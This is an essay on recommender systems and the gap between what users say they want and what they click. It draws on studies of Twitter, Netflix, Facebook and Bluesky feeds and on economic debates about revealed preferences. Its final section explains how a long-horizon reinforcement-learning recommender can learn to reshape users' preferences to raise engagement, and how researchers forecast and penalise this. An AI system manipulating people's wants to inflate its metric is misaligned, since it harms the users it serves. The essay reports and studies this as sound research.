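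When participants had plenty of time, they chose 17.8% of the films recommended by people from other groups and were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film recommended by someone from their own group. When they were rushed, the difference was 3.1 points. Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices, and tested both on the same set of new users. The model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the rest, compared with about one place for the model trained on unrushed choices.

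A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less support. Own-group recommendations had an advantage of 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, neither distinguishable from zero. If anything, time pressure reduced the advantage. The models trained on these choices still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on unrushed ones.

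Agan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can show a bias even when researchers can't detect one in the choices it learned from. A ranking could do this by magnifying a small difference. Suppose two films differ only in the recommender's name, and people have an 18.3% chance of choosing one and a 17.8% chance of choosing the other. Among a thousand people, about five more will choose the first film, but a system that sorts films by predicted choice will put it first for all thousand. It would do the same if the half-point difference were due to chance, so the models' preference for own-group names is weak evidence that rushing made these men more biased. The evidence for an effect of time pressure comes mostly from the first experiment. Agan et al. (2025) have registered a further online experiment on the idea, also titled *Automating Automaticity*.

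### Twitter's ranking and the newest tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with the newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Twitter let users switch between the two. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

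In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding them. The researchers collected the ten newest tweets at the same time. Each person then saw both sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. Some people took part up to four times, giving 1,730 pairs of feeds.

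| Tweets | Answer | Newest tweets | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All | Not wanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political only | Wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political only | Not wanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

The remaining answers were "indifferent". Overall, people liked the ranked feed slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent and stated preferences both favoured that feed as a whole.

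Participants also thought that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed some anger, compared with 52% of those among the newest tweets. In the ranked feed, 44% of political tweets were hostile to the reader's political opponents or to the reader's own side, compared with 37% among the newest tweets. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents and slightly better about their own side.

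People reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed. Anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations and happiness by 0.12. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, because they thought a platform that tests its rankings for retention would favour pleasant feelings. People who open Twitter to feel something might reasonably count the stronger emotions as a success.

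The newest tweets are a convenient baseline, but they don't measure what people want. They favour accounts that post constantly. Reuters appeared 532 times among participants' newest tweets, *The New York Times* 529 times, and an account that posts shopping deals 407 times. Following an account doesn't mean wanting everything it posts, so the ranked feed's lead of two percentage points was over a fairly weak baseline. The baseline also isn't completely independent of the algorithm, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

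The ranked feed may not have been ranked purely by engagement either. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, accounted for 1,387 of the roughly 17,300 tweets collected from it, about one in 12, compared with 151 of the newest tweets. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the tweets that people didn't want were in the feed largely because Twitter had decided to promote its owner, rather than because of predicted engagement.

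The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one at a time in a half-hour survey. X has since replaced the ranking system, so the percentages describe Twitter in early 2023. The audit is still a useful test of engagement ranking because the same algorithm had different results for different content.

### Young adults and unreliable news

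In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. They surveyed participants about the news they wanted and tracked which posts they engaged with in a mock feed. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considered unreliable.

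Kim and colleagues also interviewed the 20 people in their final sample. They excluded people whose behaviour matched their statements, because they wanted to study how people explain the gap. The sample therefore can't show how common the gap is, though the screening figures are a rough indication. Of the 38 people who otherwise qualified, 34 showed a gap, but these were people who regularly take paid surveys, and they were responding to an artificial feed.

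A click on an unreliable source can also depart from a person's considered preference because they lack information rather than self-control. A 20-year-old who wants accurate news may not know that a particular site has a poor record. A label on the post might be enough to fix this, but it would do little for someone who knows the site is unreliable and can't resist its headlines.

Participants mostly blamed the ranking, saying that they cared about quality but the algorithm favoured engagement. Kim and colleagues then asked them to design a news feed for a fictional person. Designing for someone else was meant to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. The participants' feeds had more reliable sources than a reference feed designed to maximise engagement, and participants considered them more satisfying. When choosing posts, they weighed accuracy and diversity against how entertaining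 and relevant the posts would be to that person.

Choosing for a fictional person is like planning ahead for oneself, but easier, because participants never have to use the feed they choose. The exercise shows what these 20 people thought a good feed should contain, but not that they would open such a feed every morning or enjoy it as much as they expected.

### What Netflix infers from choices

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of better recommendations on a far larger scale, using what people watched rather than surveys of what they wanted. The study covered two million Netflix users in the United States, who could choose from about 7,000 films and series. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees, and Netflix paid the sixth as a contractor.

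Zielnicki and colleagues modeled how Netflix viewers choose what to watch. In the model, each title has a value to each viewer, estimated from the viewer's history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Each day, the viewer either watches the title with the highest total or does something else. The researchers estimated the bonus from differences in what the algorithm happened to show otherwise similar viewers. They then checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some categories of title more or less prominent. Its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what viewers did.

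The model predicts that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it went back to matrix factorisation, a personalised method it used about ten years earlier. The older method therefore achieves most of the gain over random recommendations.

Zielnicki and colleagues also worked out why people who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than the average viewer who isn't. They split the difference into three parts. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the average viewer has a 0.1% chance of watching a certain film on a given day without a recommendation. A recommendation would triple that, adding 0.2 percentage points. But Netflix recommends the film to people who like similar films, and they would be 1.5 points more likely than the average viewer to watch it even without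 a recommendation. The recommendation also affects them more strongly, which adds another 1.2 points and brings their chance to 3%.

These proportions roughly match the averages across titles. Existing interest explained 51.3% of the difference, the basic effect of a recommendation explained 6.8%, and the stronger response of the people Netflix picked explained 41.9%. So Netflix is good at finding people whom a recommendation will sway. They might be people who would love the film but would never have found it among 7,000 titles, or people who find it hard to resist whatever is on the home screen. The bonus in the model doesn't distinguish between the two. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users, though they note that engagement and variety in viewing are strongly correlated with long-term satisfaction and retention.

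*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on about 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

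The researchers explain this with a simple model in which an algorithm recommends hits when it has too little data to identify a viewer's favourite title. A better algorithm recommends the favourite instead. The viewer watches the title whose true value plus recommendation bonus is highest, or watches nothing if no total is above zero.

Suppose a recommendation adds a bonus of 1, and Ann is choosing between a hit worth 2 to her and a lesser-known film worth 2.5. If Netflix recommends the hit, the hit's total is 3, so she watches it and gets a value of 2. If Netflix recommends the lesser-known film, that film's total is 3.5, so she watches it and gets 2.5. Ann is better off with the second recommendation, but engagement is the same because she watches one title either way.

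To Ben, the hit is worth −1.5 and the film −0.5, because he has other things to do. When Netflix recommends the hit, both totals are −0.5 and he watches nothing. When it recommends the film, the film's total rises to 0.5 and he watches it. Ann and Ben now watch two titles between them instead of one, so engagement has doubled. All of that growth comes from Ben, who has lost 0.5. Ann's gain of 0.5 doesn't affect engagement, and the total value to the two of them is unchanged.

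Aridor and colleagues describe both effects. Recommendations can help people who would have watched something anyway find a better match, but they can also lower the average quality of matches by drawing in people who would otherwise have watched nothing. Either effect can be larger in their model. The model also implies that everyone drawn in this way is like Ben, since a viewer who valued the film above zero would have watched it without a recommendation.

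Whether Ben has lost anything depends on what the bonus represents. Aridor and colleagues treat it as the effort a recommendation saves. If Ben skipped the film only because it was tedious to find, that saving is a real benefit and he is 0.5 better off. If the bonus instead reflects how a large picture at the top of the screen draws his attention, he has wasted an evening. Viewing figures alone can't distinguish these cases, just as Taobao's sales figures couldn't.

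### Feeds built from what people say

A platform could try to close the gap by ranking posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 18 different tweets that each person had judged. For each person, they kept the ten tweets rated highest, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's ranking did, but about as much towards the other side. Nor did people feel detectably better about either side after reading it than after reading Twitter's ranking. Participants may have wanted a calmer feed, but many also wanted one that agreed with them.

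Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race, where stated preferences were more even-handed than the feed. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. People are often embarrassed to prefer friends of their own race, but much less so to avoid tweets by politicians they oppose.

Platforms may be able to do more about this than the result suggests. On average, people wanted about 11 of their 18 tweets, so wanted tweets could often fill all ten places, and a random tie-break decided which ones were included. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with both of Twitter's own feeds, without giving people more tweets from their own side. The tweets it promoted had the same stated rating as the ones it left out. But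 the survey allowed only three answers, so it can't show whether people wanted some of those tweets much more than others.

Using hostility to order posts is a simple form of value-based re-ranking, in which a system scores posts for some quality as well as for predicted responses. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions more ambitious versions, including systems that score posts for qualities such as wisdom or compassion and let users combine these scores into their own ranking. Someone still has to choose the qualities, and if the platform does, the feed could follow its designers' values more closely than what its users want.

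Milli and colleagues simulated their rankings, and nobody used the resulting feeds. The rankings also drew on a tiny pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The pool may have contained too few polite tweets from political opponents to show whether people would welcome them.

Popowski and colleagues let people describe a whole feed. They argue that people find this hard because they don't foresee the decisions involved. The researchers call this problem the articulation gap. Someone may ask for funny posts without considering how much sarcasm they can stand, or for news without saying whether they want opinion pieces.

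In an experiment, 400 people first described the feed they wanted. Some then had an interview with a language model about the feed's purpose, the topics that belonged in it and the qualities that made a post welcome or unwelcome. The others revised their descriptions on their own, with similar instructions. A language model then used each description to choose and rank real posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds.

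Among those who had the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one based on their original description, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. The group also rated more of the new feed's posts as wanted and fewer as unwanted. People who revised their descriptions alone were almost evenly split between the old and new feeds, so the benefit didn't come just from a second attempt. The interview helped most when the first description had left out preferences specific to that person.

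For nearly three people in ten, a longer and more careful statement of what they wanted produced a worse feed. The interviewer may have drawn out wishes that sounded sensible in conversation but mattered little when people saw the posts. The ranking model may also have handled long descriptions badly. A platform that replaced everyone's short description with an interview would improve the average feed but worsen the feed for a large minority, unless it let them switch back.

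Both feeds in this comparison were based on what people said they wanted. The experiment shows that asking better questions can produce a better feed, but it didn't compare either feed with one ranked by engagement. People also judged the feeds while their stated wishes were fresh in their minds, and those wishes may change, since someone who asked for research news on a Tuesday morning may want something else on Friday night.

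Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey, like the one suggested for the pantry, to correct engagement predictions instead of replacing them. The platform would learn for which types of post the ratings differ from the clicks, and adjust the predictions for everyone:

corrected score = predicted click + predicted difference between rating and click

Suppose people rate posts by friends from their own group and from other groups equally, at 0.25 on the same scale as the clicks. The model predicts a 25% chance of a click on posts by friends from their own group and 20% on posts by friends from other groups. The correction adds nothing to the first and 0.05 to the second, so both score 0.25. The platform doesn't need to know in advance that race or religion is the problem, as long as it can detect the pattern in its data on posts and users. The correction would fix errors common to a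 type of post, but miss errors for a user whose clicks differ from their preferences in an unusual way.

### Where the gap is large, small or absent

The gap in the Twitter audit was widest for political tweets, and the ranking probably did better on everything else than the overall average suggests. Judging by the study's figures on hostile tweets, about a quarter of the tweets in each feed were political. If so, people wanted about 68% of the non-political tweets in the ranked feed and 64% of those among the newest tweets. For someone who uses Twitter for sport or jokes, engagement ranking seems to have modestly improved the feed by their own account. About 30% of participants' feeds contained no political tweets.

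The gap for politics may also depend on which side the user is on. For left-leaning users, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the newest political tweets and 16% of those in the ranked feed. For right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21% of both. More than three quarters of the participants leaned left, so some of the extra unwanted tweets may have come from people they disagreed with. If so, part of the gap reflects a wish to avoid opponents rather than the feed exploiting weak self-control.

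On Facebook, users rated posts by friends of different races about equally, and the feed departed from those ratings by about one place in 60. Agan and colleagues detected no such departure in friend suggestions. They also asked 576 adults how much thought they give to various actions on social media, entertainment services and shopping sites. The answers differed considerably between actions on the same platform. The gap between what an algorithm ranks highly and what people say they want therefore probably depends on which action the algorithm learns from, and a single service can have a large gap in one list and hardly any in another.

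The Netflix studies didn't measure stated preferences, so they can't show how far recommendations departed from what viewers said they wanted. They suggest that viewers who love hits had little to gain from a better algorithm, because the old one already recommended what they liked. Viewers with more particular tastes had been getting hits because the old algorithm didn't predict their tastes well enough, and better predictions helped to correct that. Better predictions would not have corrected Twitter's choice of political tweets in the same way, because the algorithm had presumably chosen many of them by correctly predicting that people would respond. A more accurate version would have chosen more tweets of the same kind.

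## Are people's statements a better guide than their behaviour?

The audits counted it as a fault when a feed ranked posts differently from how users rated them, which is right only if the ratings were closer than the ranking to what users wanted. When clicks and statements differ, either could be misleading. Someone who asks for serious news and clicks on celebrity gossip may be giving in to a weakness, or may like gossip and be embarrassed to say so. People also misremember what they enjoyed, and they often don't know why they did what they did.

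### The case for trusting only choices

Economics has a long tradition of relying on people's choices rather than their statements. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, count Paul Samuelson among the pioneers of economic behaviourism, the view that preferences and beliefs are only convenient ways of describing patterns in what people do. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend an especially strict version. As Dietrich and List summarise it, economists should test their theories only against choices, and two theories that predict the same choices have the same content.

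The blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes the central argument that a new theory based on evidence other than choices, such as a questionnaire, adds nothing unless it predicts choices that the old theory didn't. If it does, economists can test it by looking at choices. On this view, a user's complaint about gossip matters only if it helps predict what the user will choose.

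This is stricter than common sense, but it guards against a problem, which is that people usually give nothing up by asking for something. A user who ticks "less gossip" in a survey can still read all the gossip they like. The view also allows for self-control, as long as it shows up in a choice. If a user picks a feed without gossip when the ordinary feed is just as easy to open, an economist can infer that the user would rather not face the temptation.

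Gul and Pesendorfer are mainly concerned with how economists should explain behaviour, and they are sceptical of attempts to judge people's welfare by anything other than revealed preferences. But a company that promises to show people what they want has made a claim about their minds, so it can't dismiss a complaint just because the complaint doesn't predict clicks.

### What choices leave out

Dietrich and List think behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could use only choices as evidence and still believe that preferences are states of mind that cause those choices. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests that a choice reveals something other than the choice itself.

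They also argue that we should treat preferences like electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Scientists normally accept that the things their best theories refer to are real, unless they have reason to doubt the theories, and the best theories of economic decisions refer to preferences. This won't persuade an economist who regards a preference ranking as a convenient summary of choices. Schipper replies to Gul and Pesendorfer on their own terms, arguing that even standard economics has content that no procedure for observing choices can reveal.

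In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, which Dietrich and List discuss, a dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples can explain this, because the guest picks medium over small in one case and small over medium in the other. The guest may be following a rule of never taking the biggest, or may be trying to win the host's approval. Both explanations can fit the same choices, and the obvious way to find out which is right is to ask the guest.

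A reader who avoids the most lurid headline on the page would leave a similar record. They would click a headline when a more lurid one was next to it, but skip the same headline when it was the most lurid one there. A ranking system could learn to predict these clicks without representing the reader's wish to avoid trash.

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Sen wrote that economists need information beyond people's choices, "including introspection and discussion". Brown, who quotes the essay, gives the example of a smoker. Someone watching the smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-deserved reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

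Some wants can't be expressed by any single click. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, give the example of someone who wants online debate to support democracy. That person may click on an outrageous post because one click makes no difference, while hoping that the platform will stop rewarding outrage for everybody. The platform would have to ask its users to find this out.

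### How statements go wrong

People's answers depend on what they are thinking about when asked. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) cites research on "focusing illusions", in which people judging how satisfied they are with their lives give extra weight to whatever has their attention. A survey about news quality makes people think about news quality, so their answers may overstate how much they care about it during the rest of the day.

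The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. Infante and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which some students said whether they would rather have a coffee mug or various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it for those same sums. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. The difference is hard to justify, and the experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake. A platform might likewise get different answers if it asked people what it should add to their feed than if it asked what it may remove.

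People may also be unable to report their reasons. In the snack experiment, presumably few of those who ate because the bowl was near would have said so. Someone asked why they watched a video will probably mention the video, even if they watched it only because it started automatically.

Most of these reasons to doubt statements apply to choices too. Hunger changed what people ordered for the following week, and ownership changed what students would accept for a mug. So the weaknesses of surveys don't automatically make clicks more trustworthy. Which is the better guide depends on what the platform wants to know. Someone who has just finished an article can judge whether it was worth reading much better than they can estimate how many such articles they will want next month.

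### Asking for documentaries and watching comedies

Suppose Dan tells a video service he wants documentaries. On most evenings he puts on a comedy, laughs all the way through and goes to bed content. Unlike the pantry owner, who took steps to limit the crisps, Dan has done nothing to keep himself away from comedies.

A viewer who ticks "documentaries" but watches comedies may like to think of himself as someone who watches documentaries. In that case the service should mostly ignore his answer. He may instead be honest but wrong about what he would enjoy, having forgotten that the last three documentaries bored him. He may have been thinking of Sunday afternoons with his daughter, when he does want documentaries, while the service applied his answer to Tuesday nights. Or he may really prefer documentaries but choose comedies after work because they always look easier to watch.

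Dan's enjoyment is good evidence that the comedies satisfy him. If the service replaced them because of one survey answer, he might not like the replacements. But someone can enjoy every evening for a year and later wish they had learned something. His laughter is therefore better evidence of how he feels about tonight's film than of how he would like to spend the year.

Brown analyses such cases using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is for something like a cigarette or a comedy. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, as when a smoker wishes they didn't want cigarettes. On this account, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse having. Frankfurt's standard example of someone who fails to do this is an unwilling addict, who acts on a craving he doesn't want to have.

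On this account, Dan's answer could mean several things. If he wants to watch documentaries but keeps getting distracted, a more prominent row of them would help. If he feels no desire to watch them and only wishes he did, he will probably scroll past the row. If he is glad that he loves comedies, comedies are what he wants in Brown's sense, whatever he ticked.

Hate-watching, one of Brown's explanations for a twelve-second pause, shows why the strength of a desire isn't enough to tell us whether the person endorses it. A viewer stops on a clip of a commentator they despise because they want to be outraged. That desire is real and may predict their next pause very well, but in Brown's example the viewer doesn't want to see more clips like it. Another viewer might endorse their hate-watching, meeting friends every week to jeer at a terrible singing contest and looking forward to it for days.

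Logs rarely record endorsement, so Brown's account gives platforms more reason to ask people what they want, though people may not know the answer. Brown argues that people have to work out their second-order desires, often with help from others, and that they create some of these desires in the process. One example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She comes to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. The colleague's question helped produce the desire she then reported, and a survey question could do the same.

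It is also unclear why the endorsed desire should always take priority. Suppose Dan's parents taught him that comedies are a waste of time. His laughter might then reflect his own taste better than his wish to like documentaries does. Brown could reply that Dan would drop the wish once he understood where it came from. But that reply relies on another of Dan's judgements, which his parents may also have shaped.

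The evidence is stronger when people give something up to act on what they say than when they only complain in a survey. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The drop was modest, which suggests that they endorsed, or at least put up with, most of the time they spent on their phones.

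### Is there a rational self underneath?

Kleinberg et al. favour the reflective self, though they doubt that anyone can measure true preferences. Their view fits the pantry owner, whose small bags were a deliberate compromise. But they point out that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in predictable settings where people have had practice. If Dan has watched comedies for thirty years, he may need only three seconds to pick one he will love.

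Infante and colleagues criticise a method they call preference purification, in which economists try to work out what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They argue that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and that there is no evidence for such an agent. The criticism also applies to the idea of a considered preference, since it too asks what a person would choose under better conditions.

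In their main argument, a man called Joe takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They imagine giving Joe Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. This improved Joe knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would help his health, but he may still have no fact or rule for deciding how much pleasure is worth how much health. If so, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front. He could adopt a fixed ranking, but he would be making it up, and an observer would learn nothing from it about the ordinary Joe.

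Reflection can remove an inconsistency without showing which answer was wrong. Infante and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let a be the value to him of $500,000 and b the value of $2.5 million, with nothing worth zero. If he weighted each value by its probability, as his own theory of rational choice required, his answers would imply

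a > 0.10b + 0.89a, so 0.11a > 0.10b

0.10b > 0.11a

Savage's two answers were inconsistent. He rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and saw that, in each question, 89 tickets paid the same whichever option he chose. Both questions then came down to whether he would swap $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. He decided he wouldn't, and changed his second answer. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct solution, since he could have restored consistency just as well by changing his first answer.

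The criticism doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that customers make an error by their own standards when they pay one energy company more than another charges for exactly the same product. Clicking on a headline that promises an answer the article doesn't contain seems to be a similar mistake. Dan's choice of comedies is different, because no outside fact makes a documentary better for him.

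*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would make someone's attitudes coherent without imagining a perfect reasoner inside them, but coherence alone may not determine a single set of preferences. Savage had two ways to become coherent. Dan does too, since he could watch more documentaries or admit that he doesn't want to.

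### Agreement among imperfect measures

A platform doesn't have to choose between clicks and surveys. Kleinberg et al. recommend combining several measures, none of which has to be perfect. Suppose that Dan does have a considered preference between documentaries and comedies, that the service starts with no idea which it is, and that a survey and a watch list each point to the right answer 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and both point to documentaries, the chance that they are right is

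0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

A third independent measure that agreed would raise this to 93%. But if Dan's wish to seem cultured affects his survey answers and his watch list in the same way, the two will be right or wrong together, so the watch list adds nothing and the chance stays at 70%. Agreement between the survey and what Dan chooses in private would be stronger evidence, because different things distort them.

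When the measures disagree, Kleinberg et al. suggest reporting a range, which they compare to a statistical uncertainty interval. The service might conclude that Dan would like documentaries to fill between a tenth and a half of his evenings, with the low end based on his viewing and the high end on his survey answers. Unlike a statistical interval, which usually narrows as data accumulate, this range might stay just as wide after ten years of viewing and a hundred surveys, because more data would only show more exactly what Dan watches and what he says.

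### When there is no settled want

The range might also stay wide because Dan has no settled preference. Perhaps every Sunday he sincerely puts documentaries first, every Tuesday he is happy with a comedy, and reminding him on either day of the other doesn't change his mind. Thoma (2020) notes that behavioural economics has found ample evidence of people whose choices don't fit any consistent ranking. If Dan is one of them, he has no settled preference for the 70% and 84% to describe, and a system that confidently reported one would be wrong whichever it picked.

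The system could still model Dan accurately by representing his Sunday view and his Tuesday mood separately. It could then predict what he will say and do on each day, and that he won't feel he has made a mistake on either. This would be more accurate than a single number for how much he likes documentaries. A behaviourist could object that a system with enough data on days and times would predict the same choices without representing any conflict. But if Dan asked why he was seeing so many comedies, only the first system would contain the answer.

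The service still has to choose what to show first, so it must turn the conflict into a ranking score. Infante and colleagues describe a modest approach, which they call regularisation. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. Because the decision can't wait, the doctor can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really preferred. Economists do something similar when a model of unemployment allows only one home address for each worker and some workers have two.

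A video service could treat Dan's score in the same way, as a number it needs to build the page. In choosing the number, the service would then be deciding which of Dan's inclinations to favour, and he could reasonably expect a say in that. Sugden has proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to choose, without trying to identify the preferences behind their choices. For Dan, this might mean keeping comedies and documentaries equally easy to reach and letting him decide each night. This is hard to do on a screen, though, because one row has to go above the other, and Dan, like Joe in the cafeteria, may take whatever is in front.

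## Do recommender systems change the wants they are meant to learn?

If Dan watches whatever the video service shows him, the service will treat what he watched as evidence of what he wants. Most methods of inferring wants also assume that those wants stay the same while the system learns them. A submarine commander using sonar can safely make a similar assumption, because a pulse of sound doesn't move the object it bounces off, but a year of comedies might change what Dan wants to watch.

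Even if Dan's wants never changed, they would be hard to separate from the service's influence, because the service trains on his responses to items it chose. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. The log records that Dan picked a comedy from the top row, but not how much of that choice came from his taste and how much from the comedy's placement.

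### Wants, habits and what was on offer

Suppose comedies made up half of Dan's viewing last January and 80% this January. The service may have moved comedies to the top of the page. Dan may have got into the habit of putting one on after dinner without thinking about it. Or he may have grown fonder of comedies and now want more of them.

Each explanation predicts something different if the service brings back last January's page. If only the page had changed, comedies would fall back to about half of his viewing almost at once. A habit would keep him watching them for a while, but might lapse after a holiday broke the routine. If he had come to want them more, he would search for them when they were no longer on the top row, and he might buy tickets to a stand-up show. (He could also have discovered comedies that he would have loved all along, in which case his knowledge has changed more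 than his taste.)

Chaney and colleagues showed that recommendations can change users' behaviour even when their wants stay the same. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, who were more likely to choose items near the top of a list. In their model, a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than six times as valuable. When the recommender learned from users' choices only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect soon faded. When it kept retraining on choices it had already influenced, users' choices became more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations. This continued with each round of training, without a matching gain in how much users valued what they chose. Someone who saw only the log of choices could easily have concluded that users' tastes were converging.

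### Why a long horizon rewards changing people

Many recommenders pick whatever they predict will get the best response now. Others use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most total reward. The number of steps over which it adds up reward is called its horizon. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that a system with a long horizon has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. A preference can be easy to satisfy because the platform has plenty of content that matches it, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones.

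Suppose a woman with mixed tastes engages with five videos a day, while cycling enthusiasts engage with eight. Ten days of mostly cycling videos would turn her into an enthusiast, but during those days she would engage with only three a day. After that, she would engage with three more a day than she originally did, which would make up for the 20 lost engagements within a week. A system that maximized only today's engagement would not start showing her mostly cycling videos, even though doing so would lead her to engage with 750 videos over a hundred days instead of 500.

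This can happen without any engineer intending it. The system only needs to detect that sequences that start with a lot of cycling lead to more engagement, which doesn't require a concept of taste. Engagement figures don't count the change in the woman as either a harm or a benefit. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

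### Forecasting a shift before it happens

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate how a new recommender would shift people's preferences before they release it. They represent a person's preferences as a vector u and each item as a vector x, so that the item's value to the person is u · x. They also assume a rule for how preferences produce choices. The chance that a person picks an item from the list on the screen is proportional to how common that kind of item is in the list, multiplied by

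e^(β u · x)

where β sets how consistently people pick what they value most.

They train a neural network on old records of the lists people saw and the items they chose. The network estimates a person's current preferences, the assumed rule predicts a choice from that estimate, and training compares the prediction with the real choice. To try out a new recommender, they start from a person's history, have the recommender produce a list, simulate the person's choice, add it to the history and estimate the preferences again. Repeating this many times forecasts how the person's preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

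The forecast depends on the assumed rule for how people choose. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different estimates of preferences can predict the same choices, a version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. In their tests, the network still performed fairly well when the rule was somewhat wrong. Wrong rules also predicted choices less accurately, which would give designers some warning that a rule was wrong.

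Designers also need to decide which shifts to worry about. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They list a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they define as whatever would happen if the recommender chose items at random. The size of the departure is

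D = Σ (uₜ · xₜ − sₜ · xₜ)

where uₜ is the person's preferences at step t under the new recommender, sₜ is what they would have been under the safe shift, and xₜ is the item the person chose. If the woman now values each cycling video at 8, but would have valued it at 2 without the new recommender, each one adds 6 to D. To penalise such departures, they train the recommender to maximise the sum of three values for each item: its value by the person's current preferences, by their original preferences and by their "natural" ones.

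Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check its answers against a real person's true preferences. These users started with similar preferences and gradually adopted ones that suited what they expected to see. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose more consistently, which made those users easier to engage. The table shows the total value of what users chose, averaged over 1,000 runs.

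| Recommender's goal | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement now | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement over time | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Engagement now, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Engagement over time, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

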